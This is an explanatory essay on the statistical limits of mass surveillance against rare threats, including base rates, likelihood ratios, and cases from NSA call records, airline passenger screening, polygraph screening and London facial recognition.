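# The limits of total surveillance against rare, concealed threats

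## What does it take to find a hidden threat by watching everyone?

Mass surveillance is the monitoring of a whole population, or a large part of one, without first suspecting anyone. Governments have done it with informers, opened letters, telephone records and cameras, and more recently with software that matches faces and scans messages. They often defend it by arguing that a very few unidentified people are secretly preparing great harm, such as a bombing or the release of an engineered disease. Under total surveillance, a state, or an AI system with the powers of a state, could watch everyone all the time. No government has managed this, but cheap sensors and machine analysis have brought parts of it closer, and some writers on catastrophic risk have proposed universal monitoring as a defence against technologies that would let one person kill millions.

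Most arguments about surveillance concern privacy and power. Whether it would find its targets is a separate, more technical question. A system that watched everyone could still miss the few dangerous people, notice them too late, or flag them along with so many harmless people that nobody could tell which were dangerous.

### The four links of a search

A search for a hidden threat succeeds only if four things happen. The threat must leave a trace, such as a purchase, a message, a journey or a warm patch of ground above a buried room. A sensor must record the trace. People or software must then distinguish it from similar traces left by innocent people. Someone must act on the result in time to prevent the harm.

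The search fails if any one of its four links fails. If each link holds 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones have held, the search succeeds about 66% of the time. Perfecting the analysis alone raises that only to 73%.

Descriptions of real intelligence work tend to cover the middle of the chain. *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015), by the National Research Council, a US scientific advisory body, breaks down how the US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts and processes communications. The agency takes in signals, extracts data about events, filters the data, stores what remains, queries the store and passes the findings on. These steps begin after someone has sent a signal worth intercepting and end before anyone acts on the findings.

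The attacks of 11 September 2001 show how the last step can fail even when the earlier ones have more or less worked. Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, describe the case of two of the hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar. Covert surveillance had recorded both men at a terrorist planning meeting in Kuala Lumpur in January 2000. They later lived in San Diego and got California driving licences in their true names, and al-Hazmi was listed in the telephone directory. On 21 August 2001 an FBI analyst realised the significance of their visits to the United States. The FBI gave one agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead, 30 days to find al-Mihdhar. The attacks came three weeks after the analyst's discovery.

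Other failures and methods of hiding affect different links in the chain. A plan that exists only in one person's head leaves no trace. A sensor can record an encrypted message, but the watcher cannot read it. A camera in a London street records nothing about a wanted man who stays at home. A plotter who lives an ordinary life makes the analysis difficult. Evidence about one link is therefore seldom much help in judging another. A breakthrough in face matching, for example, does not help find what is hidden in a deep tunnel.

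### Counting hits and errors

The terms used to describe the analysis link come largely from medical testing. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 20 are planning harm, and a test flags 65 as suspicious.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Innocent people | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of the population that poses the threat, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. *Sensitivity* is the share of real threats that the test flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The four it doesn't flag are *misses*, or false negatives. The 49 innocent people it flags are *false alarms*, or false positives. The *false alarm rate* is the share of innocent people that the test flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%.

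*Precision* is the share of flagged people who are real threats, here 16 of 65, or about 25%. It is easy to confuse with sensitivity, the share of real threats that the test flags, which is 80%. Someone who confuses the two would think a flagged person is probably a plotter, when that person is probably innocent.

The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a flag separates threats from innocent people. It is sensitivity divided by the false alarm rate. Here that is 80% divided by 5%, or 16, so a real threat is 16 times as likely to be flagged as an innocent person. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) shows that, for a given base rate, precision depends only on the likelihood ratio. Before the test there are 20 threats to 980 innocents, or 1 to 49. Multiplying by 16 gives 16 threats for every 49 innocents in the flagged group, as in the table. The rarer the threat, the higher the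 ratio must be to reach the same precision.

The everyday word "accuracy" doesn't distinguish between these kinds of error. In the imaginary population, a test that never flagged anyone would be right about 98% of people but would catch no one. The European Commission (2023) wrote that the accuracy of existing tools for detecting child sexual abuse online can reach 99.9%. That may well have been correct, but the figure doesn't show how the errors divide between misses and false alarms.

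How much an error matters depends on who bears the consequences. Jonas and Harper point out that marketers who mine customer data to choose mailing recipients are typically wrong more than 90% of the time, and that this is acceptable because a mistake wastes only about a dollar of postage and a moment of someone's attention. In a terrorism investigation, a false alarm can waste weeks of police work and seriously harm an innocent person, while a missed plot might kill thousands of people.

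### Bulk and targeted collection

Watching everyone is a choice about the sensor link. Agencies use *targeted* collection to gather data on people they already suspect, and *bulk* collection to gather data on everyone, or at least on many people who are of no interest at the time.

The boundary between bulk and targeted collection is hard to draw. A 2014 US presidential directive called collection bulk if the agency used no "discriminant", such as an identifier or search term, to narrow the intake. The National Research Council committee noted that this definition gives odd results. Collection under a term as broad as "Syria" counts as targeted, even though it takes in data on vast numbers of people of no intelligence value. Collection also counts as bulk when an agency takes the whole of a signal that carries only one person's traffic. The committee instead called collection bulk if a significant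 portion of the stored data does not concern current targets. It conceded that "significant" is vague and that there is no sharp line between the two kinds.

Agencies have used bulk data more narrowly than "watching everyone" suggests. The American intelligence agencies gave the committee three kinds of unclassified example, all of which start from a name or number that somebody has already picked out. Analysts traced a known target's contacts outward, call by call; kept up with a target who was changing phone numbers or addresses; and sorted a list of identifiers by how urgent a threat the person behind each one posed. In the NSA's domestic telephone programme, an analyst could query the records only with reasonable suspicion that the target was associated with a foreign terrorist organisation. The committee observed that very little of a bulk store may ever be examined.

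Bulk collection mainly provides a record of the past. When an agency discovers a new suspect, it can look up whom that person called last year, which it could not do if it had started recording that day. The committee concluded that no software technique would fully replace bulk collection for this purpose. But this advantage depends on already having a suspect. Supporters of total surveillance imagine it doing the harder task of identifying unknown suspects from everyone's records.

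### Recognising a known item and predicting intent

Identifying a suspect without any prior lead is a different task from matching a name on a list, and the two have very different error rates. Jonas and Harper make a similar distinction between "subject-based" analysis, which follows links from known people or things, and "pattern-based" analysis, which looks for statistical signs of wrongdoing in large data sets.

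Recognition software compares new images with known ones. To find known illegal images, it computes a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of each picture and flags the picture only if the hash matches one in a database of images that investigators have already identified. To recognize a face, it scores the likeness between a passer-by and each photograph on a watchlist and raises an alert if a score exceeds a chosen threshold.

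The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, has tested one such face-matching system under fairly realistic conditions. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video of 401 actors, extras and police cadets walking among ordinary crowds past police cameras in London in 2022. With 18,000 faces on the watchlist, the system recognised people on the list 89% of the time and raised a false alarm for about 1 in 5,700 other people, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 5,000. With a list a tenth as long, the false alarm rate fell tenfold and the ratio rose to about 50,000. The participants were told to walk normally and not to look down at their phones, so the 89% does not apply to someone trying to avoid the camera.

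Facial recognition also produces few false alarms on the street. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), the London force scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, with 10 false alerts and 962 arrests. The counts cannot include misses, because nobody knows how many people on the list walked past unrecognised.

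A low false alarm rate does not guarantee that surveillance will find a threat. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that police on London's railways spent £320,000 scanning over 500,000 faces and got one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. We can't tell from these totals whether hardly anyone on the watchlist came through the stations or the software missed them.

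Prediction is much weaker than face matching. American courts use scoring tools to estimate whether a defendant will commit a violent crime if released before trial, and more than a million defendants a year are assessed this way. Pollanen puts the likelihood ratio of the current tools at roughly 2 to 6. If 3% of defendants are later re-arrested for a violent crime, a tool would need a ratio of about 32 for its "high risk" label to be right half the time. The face matcher's ratio is around a thousand times higher than that of the current tools, because a face stays much the same for years and differs from nearly all others, while a future crime may not have left anything to measure.

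Many real tasks fall somewhere in between. A draft EU law on online child abuse, assessed in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Proposal for a regulation laying down rules* (2023), separates known abuse images, new abuse images and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online for sexual purposes. A new image matches nothing in the database, but the picture itself contains evidence of the crime. In grooming, the evidence is in what the conversation is leading up to, and the early messages may read like ordinary friendliness.

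Recognition also has limits. PhotoDNA, one of the main tools for fingerprinting images, has a quoted false alarm rate of 1 in 50 billion, but CRIN's *Explaining the technology for detecting child sexual abuse online*, a guide from a children's rights organisation, notes that no independent review backs the figure and that small changes to a picture can make tools of this type miss it. More fundamentally, recognition works only if somebody has already put the image or person on a list. A correct match then establishes only that the person is on that list. In the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* (2025), a lawyer for the campaign group Big Brother Watch objected that most of the people the London cameras flagged were not wanted for arrest. A first-time attacker whom nobody suspects is on no list, so finding one still requires prediction.

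### Two explanations of past failures

One view is that searches have failed because analysts were scarce and their tools poor, and that sufficiently capable AI would end the failures. AI Frontiers' *Opt-In Surveillance Is Approaching* (2026), a commentary that takes a similar view, says China's national social scoring is crude largely because data on a whole population is hard to analyse, and predicts that AI could soon remove that bottleneck. The case of the single FBI agent with 30 days and a "routine" lead fits this view, since software could examine every lead thoroughly at the same time. Face matching in London fits it too. Critics were right in 2020 that the cameras were nearly always wrong, but false alerts fell from 87.5% that year to 0.56% in 2025, according to the local news site South West Londoner.

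The other view is that some limits come from the data, physics or the opponent's choices rather than from the analyst. Pollanen's bound applies to both neural networks and human judges because it concerns how much the available evidence differs between dangerous and harmless cases. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) applies the same idea to whole populations: if the number of real targets stays roughly constant while the population grows, flags eventually become unreliable, even when each innocent person has only a tiny chance of being flagged. Rock or distance can also weaken a physical signal until it disappears into the background. Jonas and Harper argue that major attacks are too few and too different from one another to supply a pattern, and that a plotter can defeat a search for odd behaviour by acting as normally as possible.

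The second view is less secure than it may look, at least where it rests on data. Pollanen limits the conclusion to the records that courts now hold, and a state that watched everyone would hold vastly more. Only testing could show whether the extra data would contain a stronger signal or mostly more coincidences. Jonas and Harper give both views some support. They blame the failure of 2001 on a lack of focus, which machines could fix, but reject prediction for a lack of patterns, which machines might not be able to fix.

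Past failures differ in whether the decisive information was already in somebody's files. For al-Hazmi and al-Mihdhar it was, and a tireless analyst whom the authorities listened to would probably have made a difference. But a cleverer analyst has nothing extra to work with if a plotter never wrote the plan down, or left only traces that thousands of harmless people also leave.

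## Why are most alarms false when the threat is rare?

Suppose a country has 100 million adults, 100 of whom are secretly planning an attack. The state screens everyone with a test that flags 99% of plotters and 1% of innocent people. The courtroom scoring tools described above are far less accurate than this test.

The test flags 99 of the 100 plotters. It also flags 1% of the other 99,999,900 adults, which is 999,999 people. So about one flagged person in 10,100 is a plotter. A flagged adult is 99 times as likely to be a plotter as a random adult, but a random adult's chance is only one in a million, so the flagged adult's chance is still only about 0.01%.

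Treating such a flag as near-proof of guilt ignores how rare plotters are, a mistake statisticians call the *base rate fallacy*.

### Bayes' theorem and the strength of evidence

The general rule behind this calculation is Bayes' theorem. If π is the base rate, s the sensitivity and q the false alarm rate, then

precision = sπ / (sπ + q(1 − π))

The numerator is the share of the population who are plotters and set off the test. The denominator adds to this the share who are innocent and set it off. With s = 0.99, q = 0.01 and π = 0.000001, the second share is about 10,000 times the first.

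The calculation is shorter in odds. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 999,999 by a likelihood ratio of 99 gives odds of 99 to 999,999 after a flag.

Turning the formula round gives the strength of evidence that a chosen precision requires. Pollanen states it as a lower bound. To reach a precision of α, a test needs

likelihood ratio ≥ α/(1 − α) × (1 − π)/π

The first three rows below are Pollanen's figures, and the last two apply the same formula to rarer threats.

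| Base rate | Ratio needed for 50% precision | Ratio needed for 90% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 81 |
| 3% | 32 | 291 |
| 1% | 99 | 891 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 8,991 |
| 1 in a million | 999,999 | about 9 million |

Violent re-arrest, with a base rate of about 3%, is one of the easier cases in this table, but the courts' tools, with ratios of 2 to 6, still fall well short of what it requires. Pollanen calculated one ratio directly from the records of 4,743 defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom a tool called COMPAS had scored. COMPAS had rated 39.6% of those who went on to commit violence as high-risk, and 9.2% of those who did not, a ratio of 4.3. Violence was unusually common in that data set, at 17.3%, so 47% of the high-risk labels were right. At a 3% base rate, the same ratio would make only 12% of them right, and a court that acted on the labels would detain eight or nine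 people for each violent offence it prevented.

Developers often respond to poor results by recalibrating, which means rescaling the scores so that, for example, 10% of the people given a 10% risk are in fact dangerous. Pollanen gives a short proof that this can't raise the likelihood ratio. Rescaling keeps everyone in the same order, so if the cutoff is rescaled too, the test flags the same people, and its sensitivity and false alarm rate don't change. Recalibration makes the stated risks more accurate, but it doesn't help the test separate dangerous people from harmless ones.

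Better data could do that, and a state that watched everyone would have much more data. But Pollanen also describes how more watching can weaken the evidence. Suppose a tool counts ten "risk markers", such as past arrests, and flags anyone with enough of them. In a lightly policed group, each marker appears on the records of 15% of harmless people. In a heavily policed group it appears on 35%, because the police stop and record people there more often. If 3% of each group is dangerous, and dangerous people's records look the same in both, then 64% of the people flagged in the first group are dangerous, compared with 11% in the second. The numbers are invented and the model is crude, but the mechanism is plausible. Total surveillance that recorded every odd thing people did would make a larger share of flags false across the whole population, unless the extra records also made real plotters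 stand out more.

### The polygraph and the choice of threshold

Most tests produce a score, and somebody has to choose the cutoff above which it counts as an alarm. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives a classic illustration of how unpleasant this choice can be. American security agencies have screened their own staff for spies using the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The Council's committee calculated what would happen at two different cutoffs if 10 of 10,000 employees were spies.

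| | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal staff who fail | Share of failures who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff set to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Cutoff set to spare loyal staff | 2 | 8 | 39 | 4.9% |

The stricter cutoff raises the likelihood ratio from about 5 to about 51. It also classifies more than 99.5% of the staff correctly, but eight of the ten spies pass. The committee assumed a better polygraph than the research supported, so real results would probably be worse in both rows.

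A polygraph's usefulness depends heavily on who takes it. The National Research Council applied the same hypothetical test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. Between 83% and 98% of those who failed were guilty, depending on the cutoff. The committee found that the base rate affected the number of false alarms per spy more than either the cutoff or the test's accuracy did, over the ranges it considered. An agency that has seen the polygraph work well on suspects therefore has little reason to expect it to work as well for screening.

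Passing the test is very weak evidence that someone is not a spy when the cutoff is strict. In the second row, 8 of the 9,959 people who pass are spies, or about 0.08%, compared with 0.1% of the whole staff. The committee worried that officials treated a pass as clearance. It judged that Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, would probably have escaped early detection even if he had taken three polygraph tests over 15 years of spying.

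The committee acknowledged that polygraphs might deter some spies and frighten others into confessing. These benefits come from people believing in the test, so they would remain even if it were poor at telling liars from honest people.

### An early argument against mass data mining

After the attacks of 2001, the US Defense Department began Total Information Awareness, a research programme that aimed to search very large collections of personal records for signs of terrorism. Critics soon made the base-rate argument against it, and later against the NSA's monitoring of calls and emails.

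In *The Politics of Paranoia and Intimidation* (2006), Floyd Rudmin, a psychologist at the University of Tromsø in Norway, gave a widely copied example. He supposed that 1,000 terrorists lived among 300 million Americans, and that the NSA's system identified 40% of them while wrongly flagging 0.01% of everyone else. It would flag 400 terrorists and 30,000 innocent people, so a flagged person would have a 1.3% chance of being a terrorist. Even with 90% sensitivity and a tenth as many false alarms, the chance would be only 23%. Rudmin concluded that the system was useless for finding terrorists. But it would be very good at finding people with common opinions. If 30% of Americans wanted the president impeached, a system with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false alarm rate would be right about more than 97% of the people it flagged.

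Bruce Schneier, an American security technologist, endorsed the calculation and had made a similar one a few months earlier in *Why Data Mining Won't Stop Terror* (2006), counting events instead of people. Americans generate about a trillion calls, emails, purchases and the like each year, and he supposed that ten of these belonged to real plots. A system that wrongly flagged 1% of events would raise a billion false alarms for each real plot, or 27 million a day. If it wrongly flagged only one in a million, the police would still face about 2,750 false alarms a day.

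Schneier's comparison of the search for terrorists with credit card fraud detection is more useful than these totals. About 1% of American cards are misused each year, and many thieves buy the same kinds of goods. At that base rate, about half the alarms from a test with a likelihood ratio of 99 would be correct, compared with one in 10,100 when the same test is used to find our 100 plotters. A phone call to the owner is enough to resolve a false alarm about a card. Schneier argued that terrorist plots are rare and follow no known pattern, and that false alarms about them are not so easily resolved.

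Rudmin's arithmetic is correct, but it does not show that the surveillance is useless. Schneier reprinted the analysis in his blog post *Terrorists, Data Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy*, and a reader replied that a 1% chance would let the NSA find a terrorist by looking at 100 people. Rudmin had called a 50% chance no better than a coin flip, but if an agency chose people by flipping coins, only 1 in 300,000 of them would be a terrorist. In Rudmin's first case, investigators would check 76 people for each terrorist they found. That would be a terrible basis for arresting anyone, but many detectives would be glad to have such a list of leads.

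Rudmin was too generous to the NSA when he gave his hypothetical system a likelihood ratio of 4,000, roughly a thousand times that of the tools that predict violence among defendants. A real system that tried to predict terrorism from a single look at ordinary records would probably flag far more people, and a much smaller share of them would be terrorists.

Schneier's totals exaggerate in the other direction. At ten events a day and a 1% false alarm rate, a typical American would set off about 36 false alarms a year. A sensible agency would combine the evidence on each person before investigating, instead of investigating each alarm separately. How well this works depends on how the errors of different tests are related.

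### Several tests instead of one

The computer scientists Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003) had already raised this objection in *Information Awareness*. They complained that critics imagined a system that judged each person separately and only once, with a plain yes or no. They said a realistic system could rank people by suspicion, look again at those near the top, and use what it knew about their contacts. The US Defense Department's research agency, which ran Total Information Awareness, partly funded their work. Kim Taipale (2007), who ran a technology policy centre, made the same case to the US Senate in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*. Taipale accepted that a single test with 99.9% accuracy would flag about 100 innocent Americans for every terrorist, but argued that real systems work in stages, and that only people flagged at one stage go on to the next.

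Testing in stages can raise precision even when the threat is rare. Suppose that in the 100-million example the state has three tests, each with 99% sensitivity and a 1% false alarm rate, and investigates only people who fail all three. Suppose also that the tests err independently, so an innocent person who fails one is no more likely than other innocent people to fail the next. The National Research Council explains that the sensitivities then multiply, as do the false alarm rates. Together, the tests catch 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or 97%, of the plotters and wrongly flag 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million, of the innocent. That leaves 97 plotters and 100 innocent people, a precision of about one half.

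Measuring evidence in *bits*, the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, is often convenient because bits from independent tests add up. Each of these tests supplies about 6.6 bits. Raising the odds of a one-in-a-million threat to even takes 19.9 bits, which is almost exactly what three tests supply.

Running a cheap test first saves money because far fewer people then need the expensive ones. If the state investigated anyone who failed *any* of the three tests, rather than only those who failed all three, it would miss almost no plotters but would flag about three million innocent people.

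All this depends on the tests making independent mistakes, which they seldom do in practice. Imagine the tests look at web browsing, contacts and travel. People who study extremism for a living may read the same sites as a recruit, write to the same people and visit the same places. Suppose one tenth of the first test's false alarms have an innocent cause like this, which sets off all three tests.

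| | Plotters still flagged | Innocents flagged, independent errors | Innocents flagged, a tenth share one cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one test | 99 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| After two tests | 98 | 10,000 | 109,000 |
| After three tests | 97 | 100 | 100,090 |

About 100,000 false alarms remain, and precision falls from one half to about one in a thousand. The combined likelihood ratio is about 970, or just under 10 bits, so the second and third tests together have added only half as much evidence as the first. A fourth test of the same kind would add almost nothing, because it would also flag nearly everyone still on the list. Evidence about the shared cause of the false alarms would help, such as an employer's confirmation that someone is a researcher.

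Correlated mistakes reduce the number of people wrongly flagged. In 2003 the policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, warned the US Senate that monthly screening with a 0.1% error rate could wrongly identify up to three million people a year. Jensen and colleagues pointed out that this figure assumes the system flags different people each month. If it keeps flagging the same people by mistake, the yearly total could be nearer 300,000. But those people can't easily clear themselves by being tested again.

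Jensen and colleagues also simulated a system that took people's contacts into account. They created 1,000 groups of five people and made everyone in about 2% of the groups a terrorist. A first pass gave each person a noisy suspicion score. A second pass averaged each person's score with those of their contacts, about half of whom belonged to the same group. An innocent person who scored high by chance usually had contacts with low scores, and a terrorist who scored low by chance usually had contacts with high ones, so the averaging corrected many errors of both kinds. The second pass did better than the first at every cutoff. In a version meant to protect privacy, the system did moderately well while opening the complete records of only about 10% of the people.

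This shows that the critics' picture was too simple, but not that a real system would work. One person in 50 was a terrorist in the simulation, whereas Jensen and colleagues put the real American figure at less than one in 10,000 even on very high estimates. They also acknowledged other weaknesses. The second pass doesn't help find a lone attacker, who has no guilty contacts, and plotters who know about the system can avoid calling each other. The simulation also assumed that the first test's mistakes were unrelated to who knew whom, which the researchers call "almost certainly false" in many cases. If a whole innocent family or congregation sets off the first test for the same reason, averaging their scores makes the mistake look more certain.

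### Any 15 matches out of 1,000

A state with a lot of data might also combine it by counting coincidences. Pollanen's *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* considers a system that checks each person against 1,000 suspicious attributes, such as having been near a crime scene, and flags anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching any one attribute.

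A system that flags anyone who matches any 15 of 1,000 attributes will flag some innocent people by chance. The chance that an innocent person matches 15 attributes named in advance is only about 3 in 10^35, but there are an enormous number of ways to choose 15 attributes from 1,000. An innocent person matches five on average. The number of matches approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare independent events, so about 0.0226% of innocent people reach 15. In a city of a million, that is about 226 false alerts.

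So far this is a useful warning about how easily a long list of coincidences can mislead. But the model does not support Pollanen's much stronger claim that, beyond a certain scale, no adjustment of the threshold can prevent failure. If the system requires 25 matches instead of 15, the same distribution gives about one false alert for every six billion innocent people.

A higher threshold misses more plotters, and how many more depends on how much plotters differ from everyone else. If plotters matched 20 attributes on average, the lower threshold would catch about 90% of them and the higher one only about 16%. If they matched 40 on average, the higher threshold would still catch nearly all of them. Pollanen's main results concern only innocent people, and the paper does not specify the distribution for real targets. Pollanen acknowledges in a remark that precision approaches 100% as the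 threshold rises, while sensitivity falls.

The stronger claim depends partly on assuming that the threshold stays fixed while the data grow. In one example, a border system starts with 100 attributes, flags anyone who matches at least five, and adds 50% more attributes each year. After about four years, the average innocent traveller matches five, and the system flags a large share of everyone who crosses. This could happen to a neglected system, but its operators could prevent it by raising the threshold as they added data. Doubling the 1,000 attributes to 2,000 and the threshold from 15 to 30 would cut false alerts from 226 per million people to about one in four million. If the matches are independent, more data make it easier to tell a real pattern from chance.

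Real matches are not independent, which strengthens Pollanen's warning. A thousand weak tests can share causes, just as three strong ones can. Someone who lives near one crime scene, for example, probably lives near several. By a rough estimate in the paper, if a person's movements tend to stay similar for about a month, a year of daily observations carries only as much information as about six independent ones. An innocent person with 25 matches would then usually have an ordinary reason for them, such as a delivery job in a rough part of town, and raising the threshold would reduce false alarms much less than the simple model predicts.

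### When an alarm is worth following up

An alarm that is probably false is still worth following up if the probability that it is real, multiplied by the harm a follow-up would avert, exceeds the cost of the follow-up. In the original example, with one test and about a million alarms, suppose each follow-up costs $1,000. Checking everyone flagged would cost about $1 billion and find 99 plotters, or about $10 million each. If each plot would do more than $10 million of damage, the programme saves more than it costs, even though only one alarm in 10,100 is real.

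Combining tests greatly changes the price per plotter. The state would pay about $2,000 with three independent tests, but about $1 million if the same innocent cause can set off all three.

If each wrongful investigation did $10,000 of harm to the innocent person, in addition to the $1,000 follow-up cost, the single-test programme would cost about $110 million per plotter. A million follow-ups at two working days each would keep about 9,000 investigators busy for a year, unless software could do most of the work. If the follow-up failed to recognise plotters half the time, the cost per plotter would double. The National Research Council noted that doctors seldom use a weak test to screen for very rare conditions unless they have a more accurate test for the people it flags, and that the polygraph had no such follow-up test.

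In that case the National Research Council advised against putting much trust in a numerical cost-benefit analysis. Nobody had good figures for many of the quantities, and reasonable people disagreed about how to weigh factors such as the morale of a nuclear laboratory against a slightly better chance of catching a spy. These problems are greater for mass screening, because most of the people it would harm never agreed to work in a secret laboratory.

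Under this rule, the larger the possible harm, the weaker the evidence needed to justify a follow-up. If a follow-up costs $1,000, one adult in a million is a plotter, and each plot threatens more than $1 billion of damage, the rule justifies investigating every adult in the country without testing anyone first, provided that the investigations would find the plotters. That would cost $100 billion. An engineered disease that killed millions would do far more than $1 billion of damage, so for someone who expects such an attack, false alarms alone are a weak argument against watching everyone.

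## What have mass screening programmes found in practice?

The rule for following up alarms depends on how many plotters a programme would find, and the best evidence for that is what past programmes have found. That evidence is patchy because governments publish few results and measure success differently, some by arrests and others by correct matches. They can also rarely count the people a programme missed.

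### The American telephone records

From 2006 to 2015 the NSA collected records of a large share of Americans' telephone calls. The records included the numbers, time and length of each call, but not its content. According to the official summary reproduced in *PCLOB on NSA metadata collection* (2014), the programme was meant to identify communications among known and unknown terrorism suspects, particularly those inside the United States. In 2012 analysts started from fewer than 300 suspects' numbers and traced their contacts, then the contacts of those contacts.

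The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US agency whose members could see classified files, reviewed the programme in January 2014. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The board also examined a handful of investigations closely and, as Free Government Information reported, found none in which the programme had directly helped to discover an unknown plot. In one case in seven years, the programme had arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack. The board recommended closing the programme.

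*Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?*, by Cahall, Bergen and Schneider, is a study based on public information for the Washington think tank New America. It examined what first prompted the investigation of each of 225 people charged with terrorism in the United States since 2001. In most cases it was ordinary police and intelligence work, such as informants and tips from local communities. According to SC Magazine, the study found that bulk telephone records accounted for 1.8% of cases, or about four. All the NSA's programmes together accounted for 7.5%.

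The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA snooping didn't make America much safer, report says* contrasts New America's findings with President Obama's claim that surveillance had averted "at least 50 threats". But the 50 also included successes credited to a separate programme, Section 702, in which the NSA targets particular foreigners abroad. The oversight board reviewed that programme later in 2014 and judged it valuable. Most of the 50 could therefore be genuine even if the bulk telephone records were of little use.

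A writer for the national security site Lawfare called the New America study "fatally flawed". The study does leave out plots that ended abroad or without an American charge, and it gives little weight to surveillance that helped after an investigation had begun. Some of the NSA's contributions may also have been secret. These objections apply less to the oversight board's review, because the board saw classified evidence and looked for any concrete difference the surveillance made, at any stage.

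Two of the board's five members dissented from parts of the report. One of them, Rachel Brand, argued that a preventive programme should not be judged only by whether it has already stopped an attack. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, defended the programme partly for the "peace of mind" it gave. After an attack or a warning from abroad, analysts could quickly check whether the people involved had contacts in the United States, and finding none let investigators look elsewhere. Ordinary court orders for a suspect's records could have provided much of this benefit.

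The programme's poor results show that a five-year record of calls added little to what investigators could learn by following known suspects in other ways. The results don't show whether searching for suspicious patterns would have worked, because analysts never tried it.

### Screening air passengers

European governments screen air travellers for listed people and suspicious patterns. Under a 2016 EU law, airlines send each country's passenger information unit the booking details of everyone on flights into or out of the EU and on some flights within it. Software compares the names with police and border databases, and can check bookings against criteria officials set in advance. A person must review every hit before the unit passes it to the police.

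Austria has released some results from screening air passengers. *An Explainer on the Base Rate Fallacy and PNR*, by the Austrian digital rights group epicenter.works, reports that the national unit received 7,633,867 passenger records between February and mid-May 2019. The unit recorded about 490 hits a day, or between 37,000 and 50,000 in all, depending on when screening began. Staff confirmed 51 matches, about one for every 700 to 1,000 hits, and officials intervened at the airport in 30 cases.

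A name identifies a person much less reliably than a face does. Many people share names, and clerks spell the same name differently, so most matches from a name search can be false alarms, even when the search is only for people on a list.

epicenter.works argues that the system subjects thousands of innocent passengers to possible police investigation. The Austrian figures suggest that staff cleared nearly all of them at a desk, and that someone at the airport intervened about twice a week. That is a much smaller burden on travellers, although officials still examined the records of tens of thousands of people whom the software had wrongly picked out. The figures also do not show what the 51 confirmed people had done or whether any was a terrorist.

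There are no public accuracy figures for the EU as a whole, because the law allows governments to keep them secret. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar, 2025) repeats an estimate of 500,000 false alarms a year, which assumes that the software is right 99.9% of the time. That assumption looks generous for the first stage of screening. In Austria the software flagged at least 0.5% of records, five times the assumed error rate, and nearly all those flags were wrong.

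Many travellers may accept false alarms. Wernick and colleagues surveyed 1,550 adults in Finland and estimated that they would tolerate a false alarm rate of 14.7% in air travel. At that rate, software would have flagged more than a million of the Austrian records. The researchers suggest that Finns' high trust in their authorities may explain this tolerance, but they also wonder how well people can account for harm to other people's privacy.

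The Transportation Security Administration trained officers at American airports to identify dangerous passengers by looking for signs of stress, fear or deception in the queue and questioning people who showed enough of them. In 2010 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published results for 2004 to 2008. About two billion passengers boarded at the airports involved. Officers sent roughly 152,000 of them for extra screening and referred about 14,000 of those to the police, who made 1,083 arrests. The most common reasons for arrest included immigration offences and outstanding warrants. It was not known whether the programme had ever caught a terrorist.

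The GAO also counted misses, which is rare. At least 16 people later accused of involvement in terrorist plots had passed through airports where the programme operated, on at least 23 occasions. Nobody established whether they had shown any of the listed signs, and some may have had nothing to fear on the day they travelled. Reviews of more than 400 studies, cited in the GAO's *TSA Should Limit Future Funding for Behavior Detection Activities* (2013), found that people detect deception from behaviour about as well as chance, or slightly better. By then the programme had cost about $900 million.

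The 1,083 arrests do not show that the officers could spot criminals, because police questioning 14,000 randomly chosen travellers would also find some with warrants or false papers. A government study reported that the officers did better than random selection, but the GAO found the study's data and design too weak to establish this.

### Matching faces and images

The London police cameras described earlier have a far lower false alarm rate than either kind of passenger screening. The Metropolitan Police recently reported that more than three million faces had passed its cameras in the previous year, with 12 false alerts, or about one for every 250,000 faces. It also reported a total of more than 2,100 arrests to date.

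The Metropolitan Police's log of individual deployments, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), lists four in the first days of January, in Ilford, Harrow, Harlesden and Hammersmith. Cameras scanned about 61,000 faces against a watchlist of roughly 16,800 people and raised 33 alerts. Officers recorded none of the alerts as false, but could not confirm one of them. They made 15 arrests, took some other action in four cases and took no action in 14. Correct matches often lead to no action, perhaps because some people are on the watchlist so that officers can check they are obeying a court order, and the officers find that they are.

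The software compares each face with thousands of photographs. If the force's lists were as long in 2025 as in January 2026, the 12 false alerts came from about 50 billion comparisons. The error rate can be this low because good software seldom gives two strangers a high similarity score, and because the force can choose how high the score must be to count as a match. In January 2026 it required at least 0.64. Raising the threshold removes chance resemblances first, but it also means missing some wanted people who are badly lit or half turned away.

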